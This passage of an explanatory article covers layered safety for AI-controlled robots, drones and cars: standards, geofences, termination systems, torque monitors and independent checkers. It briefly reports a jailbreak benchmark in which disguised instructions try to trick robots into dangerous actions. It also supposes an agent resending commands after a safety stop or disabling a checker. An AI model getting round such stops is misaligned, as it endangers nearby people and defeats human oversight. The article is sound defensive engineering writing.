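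The builder could use the policy layer to restrict the arm to blunt objects, but people's safety would then depend on that layer. A tool holder with a coded sensor might be better, because the safety controller could then detect which tool the arm is carrying and slow the arm down.

The revision also adds a "normal stop", used for example at the end of a shift, which must not drop the load. This suits an agent whose mission has expired, because the robot can stop safely without an emergency stop. IDEC, which makes industrial controls, lists new clauses on cybersecurity and on a single point of control, meaning that only one source can start the robot at a time. When a technician takes control with a hand-held panel, the agent must not be able to start a motion.

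On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive. A robot maker who follows it can presume that the robot meets the Directive requirements the standard covers. The listing does not apply to the Regulation that replaces the Directive in January 2027.

### Robots that have to balance

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that walks around. BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must actively balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. Existing standards therefore don't fully cover humanoids in factories.

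ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap by covering industrial robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means and need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a robot parts supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in mid-2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft, which comes before the wider vote on a draft standard.

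Suppose an agent sends a humanoid towards a worker. A scanner can detect the worker, but the robot has to stop walking and perhaps kneel before the safety controller removes power. Otherwise it might fall on them. A robot 1.7 metres tall can reach about 1.7 metres when it topples. If it also needs 0.8 metres to stop walking, the designer should allow 2.5 metres of clear floor, plus room for the worker's movement. Better person detection, such as Agility is building on NVIDIA's Halos, would let the robot start stopping sooner but wouldn't keep a robot with a faulty leg motor upright.

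### Semantic and physical safety in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes three layers of protection for robots that run its models: semantic, physical and operational. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Semantic safety covers the commonsense constraints of working around people, such as not heating a pressurised can. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls these constraints "innumerable". Physical safety means lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, that the robot triggers when needed.

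It matters what triggers a robot's safety stop. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the reasoning model, ER 2, can detect people nearby, call safety tools and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. She calls this "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards". But those standards also specify how reliable the stop must be. If only a learned model can trigger the stop, the model becomes part of the safety function, and a frozen video feed or a slow reply could prevent the stop.

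Google DeepMind says that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A robot maker therefore has to supply the safety-rated stop itself.

The research behind these models aims at certification in the long run. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV-2.0 safety tests and found three gaps in the models of the time. The models did worse with images and video than with text, they had trouble respecting the limits of the robot's body, and faster models were typically less accurate. The paper argues that closing these gaps will enable AI systems to meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. This is too optimistic, because even with a perfect benchmark score, the maker would still have to show independence,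 hardware reliability and a failure rate in real buildings.

Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, adds a method that reviews the robot's reasoning while it acts. According to Google figures reported in Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. The final success rate depends on the starting rate. If the robot had safely completed 60% of tasks near people, a relative gain of 43% would raise that to 86%, and about one task in seven would still go wrong or remain unfinished.

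Google also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of whether disguised instructions can trick a robot into dangerous actions. Infobae reports scores of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, and 82% for ER 2. UA.News reports 98.8% and 73.5%, which may be a different measure, and says the test has 1,500 prompts. Both reports show a large improvement in the semantic layer. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and at 98.8% about 18 of the 1,500 still would.

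### xZane: an action check above a telemetry stop

xZane, a hobby-scale program that sits between a language model and a device, shows the same separation more simply. Its developer described it on a forum for robot programmers (Julio, *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*) and has run it on a small ROS 2 robot, a television and a robot vacuum. The upper layer compares each proposed action with an "envelope", a list of the device's capabilities and limits declared by the installer. It never reads the user's instruction, so if the model requests 2 metres per second and the envelope allows 0.5, xZane rejects the action however harmless the instruction looked.

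A second layer reads only telemetry, the live measurements from the device. When a measurement crosses a threshold, this layer stops the device and latches, so the stop stays in force. Neither the model nor the rest of xZane can override it. Julio also intends the device's own emergency stop or other certified protection to remain in place underneath.

If the model commands the small robot to drive forward at 0.4 metres per second while a child is sitting in the way, the action check approves the command because the speed is within the allowed envelope. The telemetry layer can stop the robot if a distance sensor detects the child. If the sensor is aimed above the child's head, the only remaining safeguard is the robot's own bumper.

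Another developer replied that rewording an instruction had pushed a robot policy outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 matched pairs, which supports checking actions instead of text. The same developer's safety check fired on about 4% of harmless episodes, which would interrupt a robot doing 200 tasks a day eight times. Julio answered that the telemetry layer fires wrongly only when a sensor reports something that isn't there, which can happen because of dust, glare or reflective surfaces. This makes false stops easier to diagnose, but doesn't show that they are rare.

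Julio gave no rates for false stops or missed hazards. The forum post also doesn't specify whether the telemetry layer has its own processor, sensor and path to the motors, and the layer's independence depends on this.

### A drone that leaves its flight area

A drone's agent sends destinations, called waypoints, to an autopilot, which sets the rotor speeds. Suppose an agent inspecting a solar farm mixes up two digits and sends a waypoint in a village 600 metres beyond the boundary.

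The policy layer can reject a waypoint outside the permitted area if it has a map of that area. The autopilot may also have a geofence, a boundary stored in its software, as a backup. It compares the drone's estimated position with the geofence and can hold the drone at the boundary, land it or fly it back to its takeoff point, which is called return-to-home. Return-to-home also works when the radio link to the agent has failed, so it handles many common failures.

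A geofence shares the autopilot's weaknesses. If the position estimate is wrong by 200 metres, the drone can cross the boundary while its software still shows it inside. If the autopilot freezes while the drone is flying forward, the geofence and return-to-home freeze too. Makers can also change what a geofence does. In January 2025, DJI, the world's largest drone maker, replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

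A flight termination system ends a drone's flight when the autopilot has failed. It has its own electronics and power, and it cuts the motors, opens a parachute or does both. A person on the ground can trigger it over a separate radio link, or a separate position tracker can trigger it automatically. A fixed-wing drone can keep gliding after its motor is cut, so the system also has to force it into a spiral or open a parachute. If the drone glides 10 metres forward for each metre of height it loses, it could travel a kilometre from 100 metres up.

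### EASA's containment rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a risk assessment with nested zones for drone flights that need individual permission. The drone normally stays in the flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds this zone, and there the autopilot or pilot can still correct a problem, for example with return-to-home. Together, the two zones form the operational volume. The ground risk buffer lies outside the operational volume and is where the drone should come down if correction fails.

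Under the basic containment rule, no probable failure may take the drone out of the operational volume. "Probable" means likely to happen at least once in the drone's life. Where people or aircraft next to the area would be at greater risk, EASA also requires that no single failure, however rare, can take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. Software whose errors could directly send the drone beyond that buffer must be developed to a recognised standard.

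The solar farm drone fails the stricter rule if its geofence and its automatic termination trigger use the same satellite receiver, because one wrong position disables both. A shared battery may be acceptable on a drone with four rotors, because a dead battery stops the motors and brings the drone down, as termination would. The autopilot and the termination system must not share any part that could keep the motors running when somebody triggers termination.

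The buffer has to be at least as wide as the distance a drone can travel while falling. If a drone loses its motors at a height of 100 metres while flying at 20 metres per second, it takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground and travels roughly 90 metres forward, ignoring air resistance. If the operator needs a second to react, the drone travels another 20 metres, for a total of roughly 110 metres. A parachute that lowers the drone at 5 metres per second softens the impact but enlarges the landing area, because the fall takes 20 seconds and a wind of 8 metres per second carries the drone 160 metres in that time.

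### People under the drone

Flight termination brings the drone down, so anyone directly below is in more danger than if it had kept flying. Termination reduces the total risk only when fewer people are below the drone than in the places it might otherwise reach.

For a rough calculation with invented numbers, assume that a drone flies away uncontrollably once in 10,000 hours and that its termination system triggers by mistake once in 1,000 hours. A falling drone hits anyone within an area of 10 square metres. The field has 10 people per square kilometre and the village has 5,000. Without termination, every runaway drone comes down in the village.

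| Where the drone flies | People hit per million hours, without termination | With termination |
|---|---|---|
| Over the field beside the village | 5 | 0.11 |
| Over the village itself | 5 | 55 |

Termination makes flights over the field about 45 times safer, even though 10 in 11 terminations are mistakes, but it makes flights over the village 11 times more dangerous. A delivery drone that usually flies over houses therefore needs a parachute, a more reliable autopilot or a light airframe more than a switch that cuts the motors.

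The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) focuses on the risk to people on the ground. Its Part 107, which covers small drones that a pilot keeps in sight, makes the pilot responsible for ensuring that the drone poses no undue hazard to others if control is lost for any reason. It does not generally require a geofence or a termination system. For flights over people, two of its categories require that any injury a drone causes be less severe than that from a rigid object transferring 11 or 25 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 or 34 joules).

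A 5-kilogram drone that falls from 100 metres hits the ground with about 4,900 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance, or about 63 joules if it descends under the parachute in still air. Not all of this energy goes into a person it hits, but the gap explains why these categories suit much lighter drones. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight.

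### Three levels of monitoring in an engine controller

Cars have combined complex control software with simpler checks since electronic throttles replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. With a cable, the driver's foot moved the throttle directly. With electronics, a software fault could open the throttle by itself. German car makers agreed on a design with three levels:

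1. The first level runs the engine. It reads the pedal and other requests, calculates the torque and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition.
2. The second level uses separate code, usually on the same processor, to calculate the highest torque that the requests justify. It compares this with an estimate of the torque that the engine is producing.
3. The third level checks the processor. A separate chip sends it test questions, and the processor has to return the right answers on time.

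Suppose a corrupted value makes the first level command 250 newton-metres when the driver's light touch on the pedal calls for only 60. The second level detects the difference and cuts the fuel or disables the throttle motor, and a spring returns the throttle to a nearly closed position. If the whole processor has failed, the separate chip receives wrong answers or none and switches off the throttle motor. If the fault adds 2 metres per second squared of acceleration and the reaction takes half a second, the car gains an extra 1 metre per second and travels 25 centimetres further than it should.

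The design checks that the engine does what the rest of the car requests. If automated driving software misses a stationary lorry and therefore requests 250 newton-metres, the engine controller treats the request as valid because it cannot detect the mistake. The second level raises its permitted torque to match, and the car accelerates.

### Freedom from interference

The first two levels can share a processor only if a fault in the first can't damage the second. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls this freedom from interference. It means that no failure in one part can spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard considers three routes:

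| Route | What could go wrong | A typical defence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The engine program hangs and uses all the processor's time | Fixed time slots and a watchdog |
| Memory | The engine program overwrites the monitor's torque limit | Hardware that blocks writes to the monitor's memory |
| Communication | The monitor receives an old or corrupted pedal reading | Counters and checksums on each message |

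In ISO 26262, independence is stronger than freedom from interference because it also rules out common-cause failures. Two programs that use the same wrong pedal calibration, for example, can be free from interference and still fail together. A manufacturer that wants credit for two separate protections therefore has to show more than memory protection.

### A driving function and its checker

Engineers can apply the same idea on a larger scale by pairing an automated driving function with a simpler checker. The driving function uses cameras, maps and learned models to choose a path. The checker tests whether the path is safe and can brake if it isn't. Engineers can then put most of the safety requirements on the checker, as in a Simplex design.

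A checker needs a rule that doesn't depend on good driving. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published one in 2017 for the gap to the vehicle ahead. Let $v$ be the car's speed and $v_f$ that of the vehicle in front. The car may accelerate at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b$ or harder, while the vehicle in front may brake at up to $b_f$. The car needs a gap of at least:

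$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 6 for the car and 8 for the vehicle in front, the gap is about 39 metres.

If the driving function misjudges the distance to a lorry and commands the car to follow it at 20 metres, the engine monitor does not intervene, because the torque matches the request. The checker measures the gap with its own radar, finds that it is shorter than the 39-metre minimum and applies the brakes. For this to work, the driving function must not be able to switch off the checker in the way that Uber's test system switched off the Volvo's emergency braking.

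The checker can still miss hazards. Its radar might filter out a stationary object to avoid false alarms, or ice might reduce braking to a third of the assumed value. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when the equipment works as designed, such as a radar missing a lorry.

### When braking is not enough

A pallet falls off a lorry and lands 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 metres per second. If the checker responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car has 34 metres left to brake and hits the pallet at about 19 metres per second, or 68 kilometres per hour. Steering could avoid the collision. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, so the car would be clear after about 33 metres, including the response time.

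But the checker can only steer safely if it can determine whether the next lane is empty, where the road edge is and how much grip the tyres have. It would then need much of the perception that made the driving function too complex to verify.

Designers can reduce the problem by making the checker intervene earlier. For example, if objects might appear 40 metres ahead, a speed limit of about 24 metres per second (85 kilometres per hour) lets the car stop in time. That may be too slow for a busy motorway, but it is easy to verify. Designers can also use a predictive filter, in which the driving function proposes an escape path at every step and the checker tests it. Each path is valid only briefly, because another car may move into the lane.

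A second complete driving system can steer when the first has failed, as the backup in Cruise's cars was designed to do. This is the most expensive option, and both systems may fail to detect the same obstacle, such as a pallet. If none of these options can prevent a crash, the checker can still brake to make it less severe. A maker should count that braking as mitigation, not prevention.

### The stacks side by side

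| Machine and bad command | What can stop it | Information used | Physical means | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm puts a pressurised can on a burner | The model or the policy layer | Camera images and rules about objects | None below the policy layer, unless the burner has an interlock | Objects that nobody has labelled or foreseen |
| Arm swings at a technician | Safety controller | Scanner or door switch | Braking, then no torque | A sharp tool the assessment didn't include |
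| Humanoid walks towards a worker | Safety controller, with a working balance controller | Scanner and balance sensors | A controlled stop, then no power | A fall that starts with a fault in the robot |
| Drone heads for a village | Policy layer, geofence, then termination system | Map and position estimate, then a separate tracker or a person | Return flight, then no power or a parachute | People below the drone |
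| Engine produces too much torque | Second and third monitoring levels | Pedal, engine readings and processor tests | Less fuel, closed throttle | A wrong but valid request |
| Car follows a lorry too closely | Checker | Its own radar and a distance rule | Brakes | Missed objects, ice and cases that need steering |

### Narrowing the envelope, never widening it

In all of these designs, the policy layer may restrict the machine further than its safety functions do, but it may not loosen them. For speed, the rule is short:

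$$v_{\text{allowed}} = \min(v_{\text{agent}},\, v_{\text{policy}},\, v_{\text{safety}})$$

If the agent requests an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second, but the policy layer allows at most 0.3 and the safety controller allows at most 0.25, the arm moves at 0.25. The policy layer can lower its limit to 0.1 if a nervous patient is in the room. A fault in the policy layer could still make the arm too slow or stop it at a bad moment, but it can't make the arm exceed 0.25.

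An agent may likewise shrink a geofence or ask a car to brake earlier, but it may not enlarge the geofence or disable the car's checker. When engineers need to widen the envelope, for instance to fit a longer arm, they should do so through a new risk assessment, with the agent's accounts locked out of the settings. Muting, as in NVIDIA's forklift design, widens the envelope while the machine runs, so whatever controls the muting has to meet the standard for a safety function.

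An agent can also make an existing limit inadequate without changing a setting, for example by picking up a screwdriver, raising a heavy load or flying over a crowd. These cases are harder to handle. The safety controller should measure such conditions itself where it can. Otherwise, the designer has to choose limits that are safe for the worst tool, load or place the agent could choose.

### Restarting after a protective stop

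A machine that has stopped to protect someone should not restart just because the stop signal has ended. ISO 13849 requires a deliberate manual reset where the risk assessment calls for one. The reset must not move the machine by itself, and only allows the control system to accept a separate start command.

Google reports that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes automatically once the area is clear. Under robot standards, an arm may resume this way when safety-rated sensors cover everywhere a person could be, as in speed-and-separation monitoring. A door switch can't show that a cell is empty, and a camera can miss a worker kneeling behind a pallet. In those cases, a person needs to check the cell and then press a reset button that the agent can't operate through a tool call.

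An agent that retries after every failure may resend a command within seconds of a safety stop if it treats the stop as just another failed action. The safety controller should latch the stop, and the policy layer should report to the agent that retrying won't help.

Drones and cars need their own versions of the deliberate restart. After a flight termination, the drone is on the ground, and someone should inspect it before it flies again. A car can't wait for a button press every time it brakes hard, because it would be standing in traffic. After a collision, though, it should wait for a remote worker to release it, as the Cruise case suggests. Waymo's backlog during the power outage shows the problem with requesting human confirmation too often, so a maker should reserve the deliberate restart for stops after which someone may be under, inside or against the machine.
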